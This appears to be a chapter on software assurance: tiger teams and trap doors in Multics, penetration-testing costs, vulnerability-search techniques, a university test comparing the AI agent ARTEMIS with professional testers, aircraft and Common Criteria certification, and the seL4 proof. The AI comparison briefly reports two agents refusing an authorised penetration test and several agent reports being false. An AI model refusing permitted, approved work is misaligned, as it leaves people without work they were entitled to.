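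Karger and Schell, both Air Force officers, attacked Multics, which they later called the industry's most secure operating system at the time. Its maker, Honeywell, had turned down an Air Force proposal to strengthen it, saying it was secure enough. The two officers found weaknesses in the hardware, software and operating procedures. They could forge a user's identity, access the password file and erase the traces of their changes.

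*Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002), which reprints the report with a commentary, gives the total effort as no more than 257 working hours and $1,560 of computer time. Finding the weaknesses took 73 of those hours, including 60 on a single hardware flaw. The work needed only the skills of a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience of programming Multics. Schell made the same point about military computers in general in a 1979 article, since reprinted (Schell, 2015).

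The officers looked for only one vulnerability in each area and were sure there were others. Honeywell's next machine happened to remove all the ones they had reported, but a quick look at it revealed more. They wrote that a tiger team "can only show the existence of vulnerabilities but cannot prove their non-existence", as Dijkstra had said of tests and bugs. They did not believe patches could make such systems secure, and wanted designers to rebuild them around a core small enough to prove correct.

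Events at MIT, which ran Multics, bore them out. In February 1974, Saltzer sent colleagues *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, which covered known problems that still needed fixing there. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* later described finding and fixing flaws this way, or "penetrate and patch", as a mostly endless task. Some repairs introduced new flaws, and analysts could not repair other flaws because the system depended on them.

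Karger and Schell also tested whether anyone would notice a trap door, a concealed way into a system. They planted a harmless one in the software at MIT, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to customers, including the Pentagon. They hinted at it in their report, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when auditors at General Motors noticed an odd error code. Another of their trap doors opened only with a 72-bit password. Trying every password at a billion a second would take 150,000 years, so a tester would not open it by luck. In 2002 Karger and Schell called testing and authorised hacking "utterly useless" against this kind of threat, though they accepted that both could find other kinds of vulnerability.

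### How an engagement runs, and what it costs

A modern engagement starts with an agreement on scope, which lists the machines the testers may attack and the things they must not do. It also sets an end date, which a real attacker does not have. The testers survey the system, look for weaknesses and confirm that each one is real. They write a report that ranks the findings by severity. The owner fixes the weaknesses, and the testers retest the system to check that the fixes work.

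*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which ten professionals attacked the computer science networks of a large research university, which contain about 8,000 machines. Each had up to ten hours of active work within four days. The rules forbade destructive actions, and the university's staff fixed what the testers reported. Although the university already scanned for known vulnerabilities every month, each tester found at least one critical vulnerability, the kind that gives an attacker control of a machine.

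Most engagements last longer, typically one to two weeks. This one was also gentler than a real attack, because the university's staff knew about it and approved actions they would normally have blocked, so the test couldn't show whether they would have noticed an intruder. Caution is understandable on a live system. Karger and Schell crashed MIT's computer twice through typing errors.

Lin and colleagues cite an average US salary for penetration testers of $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour. They paid each of their ten testers $2,000 for ten hours, or $200 an hour. A two-week engagement with two testers takes 160 hours, which costs $9,600 at the salary rate and $32,000 at the rate they paid. The salary rate leaves out overheads and profit, so a client should expect to pay well above it. Neither total includes the owner's cost of fixing what the testers find.

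### Four ways to search one program

A client also has to choose which kind of vulnerability search to pay for. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compared four kinds on OpenMRS, a medical records system of nearly 4 million lines of code that clinics and hospitals use in countries such as Haiti and Tanzania.

In exploratory attack, testers try whatever their experience suggests. In systematic attack, they write test cases (131 in this study) from a published security standard and work through them. Automated attack tools send malformed inputs to the running program. Static analysis tools scan the source code for suspicious patterns without running it.

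| Technique | Vulnerabilities found | Of these, more severe | Found by no other technique | Average found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory attack | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Systematic attack | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Automated attack | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Static analysis | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

The four techniques in the study found 1,033 vulnerabilities in total. Static analysis found by far the most, but more than four fifths of its findings were minor. Exploratory attack found the largest number of severe ones, including 119 of the 150 severe injection flaws (SQL injection is one kind). Systematic attack found few, but it was the only technique to find vulnerabilities in all nine risk categories the study covered. Only 30 of the 1,033 vulnerabilities were found by more than one technique, and only one of those by all four.

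The hourly rates are weaker evidence than the counts. They come from 12 teams of graduate students, most with little security experience, who reported their own times. When the researchers used static analysis themselves, they found an estimated 18 to 32 vulnerabilities an hour, many times the students' rate. A company with practised staff might therefore find static analysis the most productive technique. The exploratory count also reflects a lot of labour. 62 students spent three hours each on it and submitted 484 reports, which the researchers reduced to 185 distinct vulnerabilities.

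Andrew Austin and Laurie Williams had earlier tried the same four techniques on two smaller medical records systems, OpenEMR and Tolven. These are the results in Austin, in *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems*:

| Technique | OpenEMR: found | Hours | Tolven: found | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory attack | 12 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Systematic attack | 63 | 67 | 37 | 67 |
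| Automated attack | 710 | 10 | 22 | 1 |
| Static analysis | 1,321 | 40 | 50 | 18 |

In the earlier study, automated attack was the fastest technique, finding 71 vulnerabilities an hour on OpenEMR, whereas in Elder and colleagues' study of OpenMRS it was the slowest. Much of the difference may come from how the studies counted vulnerabilities. Elder and colleagues merged alerts with the same underlying cause, which left one vulnerability for about every 34 genuine alerts from automated attack. They suspect that the earlier study counted each alert separately. If OpenEMR had the same ratio, its 710 vulnerabilities would become about 21, close to the 23 in OpenMRS. The hours in the earlier study also leave out the time the tools ran unattended, while those for systematic attack include 60 hours spent developing the test plan.

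In both studies, different techniques found different vulnerabilities. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, which adds a third medical system, found that none of the four techniques discovered every type of vulnerability and that their results hardly overlapped. Williams worked on both projects, and all four programs handle medical records, so the pattern might be weaker elsewhere.

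### The chance of finding nothing

In Tolven, 15 hours of exploratory attack found no vulnerabilities, while the other three techniques found 109. A hospital that had paid only for the exploratory test would have received a clean report.

Suppose a program has n vulnerabilities and a team has the same independent chance p of finding each one before its time runs out. The chance of a clean report is then (1 − p)ⁿ.

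| Chance of finding each vulnerability | Clean report if there is 1 | If there are 5 | If there are 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | about 1 in a million |

A clean report is therefore decent evidence that a program does not have many vulnerabilities, but it does little to rule out one or two, and an attacker may need only one.

The university test gives some idea of a realistic p. The ten professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities, and each found between 3 and 13, with an average of about 7. The average tester found 14% of what the group found, and a smaller share of all the vulnerabilities present. Two of the vulnerabilities were each found by most of the testers, while most of the others were found by only one or two. Ten hours is not long for 8,000 machines, so a team that spends two weeks on one application should do better.

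If we take 14% as a tester's chance of finding each vulnerability, the tester would miss all of five vulnerabilities 47% of the time. If the owner starts out 80% sure that the system has five vulnerabilities and otherwise thinks it has none, they should still be 65% sure after a clean report. A second clean report from an independent tester lowers this to 47%, and it takes six such reports in total to get below 5%. If all the testers have the same training and tools, the later reports add much less. Karger and Schell wrote that a team's clean result "only indicates that the particular team failed to find any".

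### Estimating what two teams missed

When two teams do find vulnerabilities, the owner can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish are in a second catch.

Suppose the first team finds 20 vulnerabilities and the second finds 15, with 5 in common. The second team found 5 of the first team's 20, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the vulnerabilities in the system, its 15 are a quarter of the total, which must be 60:

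20 × 15 / 5 = 60

The teams have found 30 different vulnerabilities between them, so about 30 remain. This is a rough figure, because the estimated total would be 75 if the teams had 4 vulnerabilities in common and 50 if they had 6.

The method assumes that the second team is no more likely to find the vulnerabilities the first team found than the ones it missed. Teams with similar methods break this assumption, because both find the easy ones. If both teams had found the same 10 vulnerabilities, the estimate would fall to 30. Together the teams would have found 25, so the owner would conclude that only 5 were left, when perhaps the overlap was large because the teams thought alike. The estimate also leaves out vulnerabilities that neither team knows how to look for, so it would still be 60 even if there were 100 of those.

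Teams that look for different things cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. In OpenMRS, exploratory attack found 185 vulnerabilities and static analysis found 823, with one in common, so the formula gives an absurd total of 152,255. An owner who wants a usable estimate needs two teams that look for the same kinds of vulnerabilities but don't share the same habits, which is difficult to arrange.

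### Bounties and rediscovery

A company can get a more varied group of people to search for vulnerabilities by offering a bug bounty, which rewards any outsider who reports one. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner studied the bounties for two web browsers in 2013. Google had paid about $580,000 over three years for 501 vulnerabilities in Chrome, about $1,160 each. These made up 28% of the vulnerabilities Google listed in its security advisories in that time. Mozilla had paid a similar sum for 190 vulnerabilities in Firefox. The researchers thought the cost of both programmes compared well with that of hiring full-time staff.

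A lack of bounty submissions is even weaker evidence of security than a clean red-team report, because the company doesn't know how long anyone spent looking. Bounties also tend to pay far more for critical vulnerabilities, which gives people little reason to report small ones.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, studied how often separate searchers find the same vulnerabilities. Their 2017 report, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, used more than 200 exploits for vulnerabilities that were secret when a private group found them. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year, and that a vulnerability takes 6.9 years on average to become publicly known. A company's own team could therefore work hard for a year and still miss most of the vulnerabilities an attacker already knows about. The true overlap is probably higher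 than 5.7%, because other groups may also keep their finds secret. It may also have risen since people began using AI to search for bugs on a large scale in 2026, if many of them now use the same few models.

### AI agents against professionals

The university test also compared the ten professionals with several AI agents, scoring everyone on the difficulty and severity of their findings. Lin and colleagues had built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, which splits the work among many copies of a model and checks findings before it submits them. They ran two versions of it. The version that used a mixture of models came second overall, behind one professional. The version that used only OpenAI's GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals.

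The paper's abstract contrasts $18 an hour for AI with $60 for a professional. The $18 version is the weaker one, however. The one that beat nine professionals cost $59 an hour, so on price alone it was level with them. The comparison looks better for AI when we divide the cost by the number of valid findings:

| Tester | Cost of ten hours | Valid findings | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | $182 | 6 | $30 |
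| ARTEMIS, mixed models | $590 | 9 | $66 |
| Average professional, at $60 an hour | $600 | 6.9 | $87 |
| Average professional, at the $2,000 fee | $2,000 | 6.9 | $290 |

These costs leave out the people who supervised the agents. A researcher watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, and a university staff member monitored the network. Somebody also had to weed out false reports. Five of the 11 reports from the GPT-5 version were false, as were 2 of the 11 from the other version, while most of the professionals submitted no false reports.

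Other agents did much worse. Two refused the task, one stalled early and found nothing, and OpenAI's Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes. The test included only ten people and one network, so the exact ranking means little, and newer models have since replaced all those tested.

ARTEMIS and the professionals also missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS, which handled graphical interfaces badly, reported only minor problems on the same system and moved on. Both versions of ARTEMIS found a flaw in an old server that all the professionals missed, because they gave up when their browsers would not open its page. Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They concluded that it could exploit these vulnerabilities and had mainly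 failed to identify where to look.

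## What does certification cost, and what does a certificate promise?

A client can ignore a red team's report, but airlines and some government departments may use only products that an outside authority has certified. Airliner software usually qualifies by meeting a standard called DO-178C. Security products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart-card chips go through an international scheme called the Common Criteria.

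### Aircraft software

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies whole aircraft and engines, never software by itself, because many dangers come from unexpected interactions between systems. In 2009, for example, a Boeing 747 retracted its wing slats during take-off because of false signals from its thrust reversers.

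The manufacturer first works out what would happen if each function on board failed. A function can fail by doing the wrong thing or acting when it shouldn't, and both are often worse than stopping. The worst consequence determines the software's level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B (1992) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | 1 in a billion | 66 |
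| B | Hazardous: safety margins shrink greatly, or the crew cannot cope reliably | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor | – | 28 |
| E | None | – | 0 |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough arithmetic. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which totals about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 ways to lose an aircraft. To expect no catastrophic failures during the type's lifetime, engineers must make each kind of failure rarer than once in a billion hours. Many types now fly far more than 10 million hours, but regulators still use the figure.

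DO-178C replaced DO-178B at the end of 2011. AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?* describes its changes to the core guidance as relatively modest. Level A now has 71 objectives, according to seL4, a project that develops a mathematically verified operating-system kernel. An objective states what the developers must achieve and lets them choose how. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The developers write plans for building and checking the software.
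2. They turn the requirements for the aircraft system into high-level requirements for the software, and these into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from.
3. They write the code and record which requirement each part of it serves.
4. They derive tests from the requirements and run them on the finished program.
5. They measure how much of the code those tests exercise. Level A demands modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the strictest of the three coverage measures described earlier.
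6. People outside the development team carry out some of the checks.

The links between requirements, code and tests are called traceability. If a fuel pump must stop when its tank is full, an inspector can follow the records from that requirement to the lines of code that stop the pump and the test that fills the tank. A test derived from a written requirement can also show that the programmer forgot to write some code, which coverage alone can't.

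Rushby points out that MC/DC, besides making testing thorough, forces developers to write requirements about as detailed as the code, because tests based on vaguer requirements can't reach full coverage. It also reveals code that the tests never reach, which is useful because supposedly unreachable code has sometimes run in practice.

Some of the objectives concern the product itself, including the tests, their coverage, and the reviews of requirements and code. Others concern the process, including the plans, version control and the independence of the checkers. The FAA leaves much of the inspection to engineers who work for the manufacturers but have its approval. Rushby admits that this looks like a conflict of interest, but such engineers may know the system better than an outsider, and they make far more inspection possible.

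### Security products

The Common Criteria let a product's vendor decide what the product will be judged against. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) described the American version of the scheme in *Information Assurance* (GAO, 2006). The vendor writes a "security target", which lists the product's security functions, the setting it will run in and the assurance level the vendor wants. The vendor then chooses one of ten accredited laboratories and negotiates a price. The laboratory studies the vendor's documents and tests the product against the security target. Government validators review the laboratory's work, issue a certificate and add the product to a public list.

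There are seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. seL4 summarises what each requires of the vendor's development documents:

| Level | Description of what the product does | Design | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Basic | – | – |
| EAL2 | Covers functions that enforce security | Basic | – |
| EAL3 | Complete summary | Architecture | – |
| EAL4 | Complete | Divided into modules | Supplied |
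| EAL5 | Complete, semi-formal | Modules, semi-formal | Supplied |
| EAL6 | Complete, semi-formal | Complete, semi-formal | Fully mapped to the design |
| EAL7 | Complete, mathematical | Complete, mathematical | Fully mapped to the design |

EAL6 and EAL7 also require a mathematical model of the security policy. Even EAL7 does not require a proof that the code matches the design. The scheme covers the vendor's process, including how it controls versions and maintains the product. The laboratory also examines the product itself by running its own tests and searching for vulnerabilities.

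A higher level means the vendor supplied more evidence and the laboratory examined it more closely. It doesn't show which attacks the product can resist. In 2006 the Solaris 10 operating system received an augmented EAL4 certificate, according to lecture slides by the computer scientist Gernot Heiser (*Formal Verification and seL4*, 2023). The evaluation used a standard set of requirements, the Controlled Access Protection Profile. GAO describes that profile as protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security, so the certificate gave little assurance against determined attackers. Heiser lists Windows 2000, Mac OS X and two versions of Linux among the other certified systems, and comments that such systems are regularly hacked.

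The government committee that requires these certificates for national security systems says that a product's listing means the product met the vendor's claims, but does not by itself mean the product is secure. If the laboratory finds a flaw in one of the claimed functions, the vendor can fix the flaw or remove that function from the evaluation.

Evaluations find flaws, however. Officials told GAO that nearly all products had flaws, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said that evaluation had improved how they developed software. But GAO found that nobody had measured how well the scheme worked. The laboratories had records of flaws and fixes, but their confidentiality agreements with vendors had kept officials from collecting those records.

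### Fees, delays and $1,000 a line

In the mid-2000s, an official of the American scheme said an EAL4 evaluation cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years. Evaluations of simpler products, such as network switches, cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months. These prices leave out much of the vendor's own work. Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to write the required documents before testing could start.

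Delays in certification also matter because a certificate covers one version of a product. In FCW's *GAO* (2006), a director at Cisco said that 10 to 18 months was common and that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. Ten of the 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products told GAO that the listed versions were not the latest. An agency might therefore have to choose between a certified version and one with more recent security fixes. Jonathan Shapiro of Johns Hopkins University, a prominent critic, told Route Fifty (*Under attack*, 2007) that evaluation was no worse than any other kind of inspection but was not cost-effective.

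People often cite a cost of $1,000 per line of code for EAL6, one of the higher levels. Heiser gives this figure in his slides as a rule of thumb and credits it to Green Hills, with no further reference. Green Hills is a software company whose operating system INTEGRITY-178B received an augmented EAL6 certificate in 2008. It knew the costs first-hand, but it also gains if customers believe a competitor would have to spend as much. Heiser has an interest too, because he helped create seL4, which he presents in the slides as cheaper.

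The figure covers design, programming, evaluation and certification together, so we can't tell from it how much certification adds. It also seems to be based on one small product, evaluated on fairly simple hardware. For a program of that kind, $10 million for 10,000 lines is believable as a rough total. At the same rate, SQLite's 156,000 lines would cost $156 million, but nobody has shown that the rate applies to a database. In 2010 the US National Security Agency concluded that ordinary computer hardware was too complex to evaluate against INTEGRITY's requirements. According to Heiser, the agency then stopped certifying products at EAL5 and above.

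Costs for DO-178C are harder to find, because aircraft software companies do not publish their data. Rushby says only that the standard removes programming mistakes "at great cost". SQLite's developers started with a working program and still needed ten months of intense effort to reach full MC/DC, which is one of the standard's 71 objectives. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that Airbus and Dassault Aviation made savings by replacing some tests with mathematical proofs, because they could repeat the checks more quickly after each change.

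### Eighty evaluations of one flaw

Infineon's security chips are used in passports, computers and the small hardware keys that people plug in to log in to websites. The chips prove their identity with digital signatures. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that an attacker with physical access to a chip could extract its secret key. Roche estimated that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years and gone undetected in about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. All of these included a search for vulnerabilities at one of the two most demanding grades.

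To sign a message, the chip picks a new random number k and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

Here d is the secret key, h is a digest of the message, r is a number derived from k, and N is a public constant. The signature consists of r and s, so anyone who learns k for a single signature can work out d. Calculating k⁻¹ took slightly different amounts of time for different values of k. Infineon had disguised k by multiplying it by another random number, but that number was too short to hide k.

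Roche opened the plastic case of a YubiKey, a popular login key, and held a probe near the chip for a few minutes to record its electromagnetic signals. His computer then took about a day to recover the secret. The equipment cost about €10,000. An attacker would also have to borrow the device without the owner noticing and, for many accounts, know the password. Roche still recommends using an affected key rather than none.

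If each of the 80 evaluations had had an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, all of them would have missed it about once in 4,600 cases. The evaluations were clearly not independent, since they covered versions of the same Infineon library. The evaluators probably also shared the belief that the algorithm, a method of computing k⁻¹ that goes back to Euclid, was safe against this kind of attack. Experts considered it safe, according to a 2020 paper that Roche quotes, and Roche knew of no earlier attack on it. Evaluators who checked for every published attack would therefore have passed the chip. The evaluators had access to the source code, which Roche did not. He spent two years on the work, with long breaks, and at one point gave it up.

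Infineon had a corrected library by July 2024, but most chips already in use cannot be updated. *EUCLEAK*, from heise online, reports that Germany's security agency had to recertify some products, which met the criteria only with new software.

### Certified software in the air

Aviation's record is much better. Rushby wrote in 2012 that nobody had attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. Software had also saved many lives, because a warning system that depends on it had largely eliminated crashes in which disoriented pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes once caused half of all aviation deaths.

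The record no longer stands, because Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong.

Rushby had already found that essentially all failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. Peter Ladkin's list of incidents shows the same pattern. When a Lufthansa A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, for example, its software was following requirements that were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. Traceability can't prevent such failures, because the code and the tests come from the same requirements.

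Some incidents are harder to classify. In 2005 a Boeing 777 near Australia made manoeuvres its pilots had not commanded. New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B* attributes this to a software error that let the aircraft use data from a failed accelerometer, and says the testers had not considered all possible inputs. One could equally say the requirements left out that case.

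On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 briefly pitched down without a command from its pilots. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) identifies the flight as a JetBlue service from Cancun to Newark. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that tilt the aircraft. According to AeroMorning, the problem affected one type of this computer when it ran the updated software version L104, but not earlier versions.

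On 28 November the European regulator EASA ordered airlines to replace L104 before the next flight. Its later directive, *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (EASA, 2026), says that in the worst case the elevators could move with enough force to exceed the aircraft's structural limits, but it still calls the computer only a possible contributing factor. The recall covered around 6,000 A320s (ch-aviation, *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, 2025). For most aircraft, the fix was essentially to undo the recent update (ch-aviation, *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*, 2025).

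*Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (FAA, 2026) estimates that about 550 American aircraft might need the change, which would take three hours' work and cost $255 per aircraft, or $140,250 in total. The total excludes parts and cancelled flights. An approved update had made a flight-control computer more vulnerable than the version it replaced, so the older version's good record did not apply to the new one. But the regulators acted 29 days after a single event, in which the autopilot stayed on and the rest of the flight was normal. The cloud companies whose outages were described earlier have no regulator that can shut down their software overnight.

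### Rushby's question

The aviation rules limit how often each kind of failure may happen, while DO-178C calls for evidence that the software is correct. At higher software levels, developers do more of the same kinds of work. Rushby asked how more evidence of correctness can show that failures are rarer, given that testing can't confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours. In his earlier slides, *Scientific Certification* (Rushby, 2006), he wrote that such standards give no causal or evidential link between the processes they prescribe and the safety goals.

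His own answer builds on Bertolino and Strigini's idea that a program may have no dangerous bugs at all. Rushby calls such a program perfect. It must never fail dangerously, so it has to meet the requirements its developers should have written, even if they wrote different ones. A perfect program can't fail, which gives

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Work on correctness can lower the chance that software is imperfect, and testing can lower the chance that imperfect software fails. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and rely on tests to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Aircraft regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will certainly fail, so they rely entirely on a low chance of imperfection. On that assumption, for Level A software to fail less than once in a billion hours, the chance that it is imperfect would have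 to be about one in a billion.

Rushby doesn't believe this. He thought, based on the known incidents, that recent software might fail about once in 10 million hours, or more often. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft heavily, which might already keep the second factor below 1 in 1,000. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about a 1 in 10,000 chance that Level A software is imperfect. He calls this a sketch, and it mixes failures per hour with failures per use, but it is far easier to believe that reviews and tests achieve 1 in 10,000 than 1 in a billion.

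In the later *Explaining Certification*, Rushby credits the A320 family with 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, that record alone implies only a 1 in 11 chance that the fleet will avoid such a failure for the billion hours that may remain in its life. Rushby suggests that certification supplies the stronger starting belief people need, by giving them grounds to think the software has no dangerous faults.

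The standard may be only part of the reason aircraft software has been safe. Few companies make aircraft systems, and most have long experience and a strong safety culture. Designs change slowly, and investigators examine every accident and incident. Rushby worried that manufacturers were sending more software work to firms without that experience and culture while supervising them less closely. If the culture produced much of the safety, a new supplier could meet every objective in the standard and still deliver worse software.

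Little evidence separates these explanations. Andy German reported that static analysis found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B software. This could mean that the extra work at Level A achieves little, but in DO-178B Level A added only one objective to those of Level B, along with stricter demands for independence, and static analysis detects only some kinds of mistake.

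Rushby wanted the people who wrote the standard to set down their argument for why its objectives make software safe. Some industries already require each manufacturer to make such an argument in a document called a safety case. Others can examine a written argument, but it may still be a bad one. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless.

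## Does mathematical proof guarantee correctness, and at what price?

People have to judge a safety case, and they may accept a bad one. In formal verification, the argument is a mathematical proof, and a program called a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof shows that a model of the code, which describes mathematically what each instruction does, meets a specification for every input.

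### A proof about two lines

This function should return the larger of two integers:

```
if (a > b) return a;
return b;
```

The specification requires the result to equal `a` or `b` and to be at least as large as both. The proof has two cases. If `a` is greater than `b`, the function returns `a`, which is at least as large as both. Otherwise `b` is at least as large as `a`, and the function returns `b`. The function therefore meets its specification for all 2⁶⁴ pairs of 32-bit integers, which would take 585 years to test at a billion pairs a second.

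A similar function should return the size of a number without its sign, so its result must never be negative:

```
if (x < 0) return -x;
return x;
```

A checker with an accurate model of Java would reject the simple proof that relies on `-x` being positive whenever `x` is negative. The smallest `int`, −2,147,483,648, is one further from zero than the largest, so its positive counterpart doesn't fit, and Java returns the negative number unchanged. Bentley's proof of binary search had the same weakness because it treated integers as unlimited.

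### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no tool can correctly determine, for every program and every specification, whether the program meets the specification. His theorem covers every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none have.

To see why, suppose a tool could always determine whether a program returns zero on every input. For any program P and input x, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs P on x, and then returns zero. The new program returns zero on every input exactly when P finishes on x. The tool could therefore determine whether any given program finishes on any given input, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

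Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs. People can still prove a particular program correct, as with the two lines above, and programmers can make this easier by writing simple code. Automatic tools therefore sometimes give up, raise false alarms or miss bugs. Strictly, the theorem applies to computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but far too many to check one by one.

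### The seL4 kernel

The best-known proof about infrastructure software concerns seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug there can compromise the rest of the system. A microkernel keeps this part small by moving jobs such as controlling devices into ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described what they believed was the first complete proof of correctness for a general-purpose kernel. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written in the processor's own instructions.

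The team described the kernel at three levels: an abstract specification of 4,900 lines that states what each operation does, a more detailed specification of 13,000 lines that includes the data structures and algorithms, and the C program itself. Using a proof tool called Isabelle, the team showed that the detailed specification allows everything the C program can do, and that the abstract specification allows everything the detailed one can do. The C program therefore never departs from the abstract specification. The proof holds whatever the programs running on the kernel do, so it also covers malicious ones.

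Most of the work went into invariants, which are properties that every operation in the kernel must preserve. The team proved more than 150 of them, including that any reference the kernel might follow leads to an object of the expected type. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash, loop forever or contain a buffer overflow that an attacker could exploit.

People wrote the 200,000-line proof by hand. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* estimates that a printed copy would make a stack half a metre high. The proof covers 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, with about 27 lines of proof for each line of code it covers.

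Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before the team began proving it in earnest, and the proof then exposed another 144. Most were simple mistakes, such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a vulnerability. In one, the hardware used 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but the code checked for zero. The earlier stage of the proof had led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half to fix design bugs. Comparing 144 with 16 somewhat understates what testing can find, because nobody had yet tested the C code as thoroughly as SQLite's developers test theirs.

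### Why the published costs differ

Reported effort ranges from 20 to 25 person-years, and reported cost from under $400 to $700 a line, because the reports include different things. The main sources are the 2009 paper, the same team's later *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014), and Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*.

| Source | Person-years | What they include | Cost per line |
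|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues, 2009 | About 20 | The proof, including 9 years on tools and libraries | – |
| *Comprehensive Formal Verification*, 2014 | 22.7 | The proof and tools, plus 2.2 years to design and write the kernel | $362 |
| The same, estimate for another kernel | 8 | Kernel and proof, reusing the tools | $127 |
| Klein | 25 | Everything, including exploratory work and models the team dropped | $700 |
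| The same, kernel verification only | 12 | The proof without most of the tools | Under $350 |
| The same, estimate for similar code | 8 to 10 | The proof, reusing the tools | About $230 |

Klein's total of 25 person-years is only 10% more than the 2014 figure, but his cost per line is nearly double, so he must have assumed a higher price for a year's work, fewer lines, or both. Toby (2015), a researcher at the institute that built seL4, wrote that 25 was the raw figure people quoted around 2012 and recommended the 2014 paper instead.

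The figure of "less than $400" comes from a 2016 blog post, *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*. According to the post, the figure excludes one-off spending on tools and proof libraries, but the $362 in the 2014 paper includes it. All these figures are below the $1,000 a line that Klein quotes for EAL6 certification. The 2009 paper misprinted that $1,000 as $10,000.

Ordinary software is still cheaper than verified software. The blog post estimates that Pistachio, a well-made kernel with no proof, cost a half to a third as much as seL4. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, estimates that verified software costs about five times as much as good conventional embedded software.

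Later changes to the code also require more proof work. When the seL4 team added a simple operation that took a day to write, updating the proof took less than a week. But another change, which affected under 5% of the code, broke many invariants and took about a person-year to verify, which would be too slow for a team that releases new code every day.

The 2016 post suggests that the effort of proving a program correct grows roughly with the square of its size. SQLite has about 18 times as many lines as seL4, so by this rule its proof would take about 320 times as much effort, or 3,500 person-years, excluding the work of building the tools. Klein was more hopeful about applications, because programmers can divide them into separate modules more easily than a kernel, but he considered a full proof infeasible for systems with millions of lines.

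### What the seL4 proof assumes

A proof about a real computer has to start from assumptions about it. seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them:

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines for Arm processors) | This code handles entry to and exit from the kernel |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | A faulty chip or a cosmic ray can change the memory |
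| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | The model leaves the caches out |
| The start-up code is correct (about 1,200 lines) | The proof begins once the kernel is running |
| The team identified every condition needed for the kernel's own use of virtual memory | The proof checker can't tell whether one is missing |
| Devices do not write to memory directly, or do so only where they should | A badly controlled network card could overwrite the kernel |
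| The model includes every way secrets can leak (for the secrecy proof only) | The model leaves out timing, so a program might learn a secret from how long something takes |

The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler, which translates C into processor instructions, was correct. The team later built a tool that checks the translation automatically, so on some processors the proof now covers those instructions too.

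Testing relies on assumptions too. Klein, Andronick and colleagues point out that testers seldom use the exact machine that will run the software, and must assume that their inputs resemble real ones. Some memory management faults come from wrong data rather than a wrong path through the program, so even the test coverage that aviation requires could miss them.

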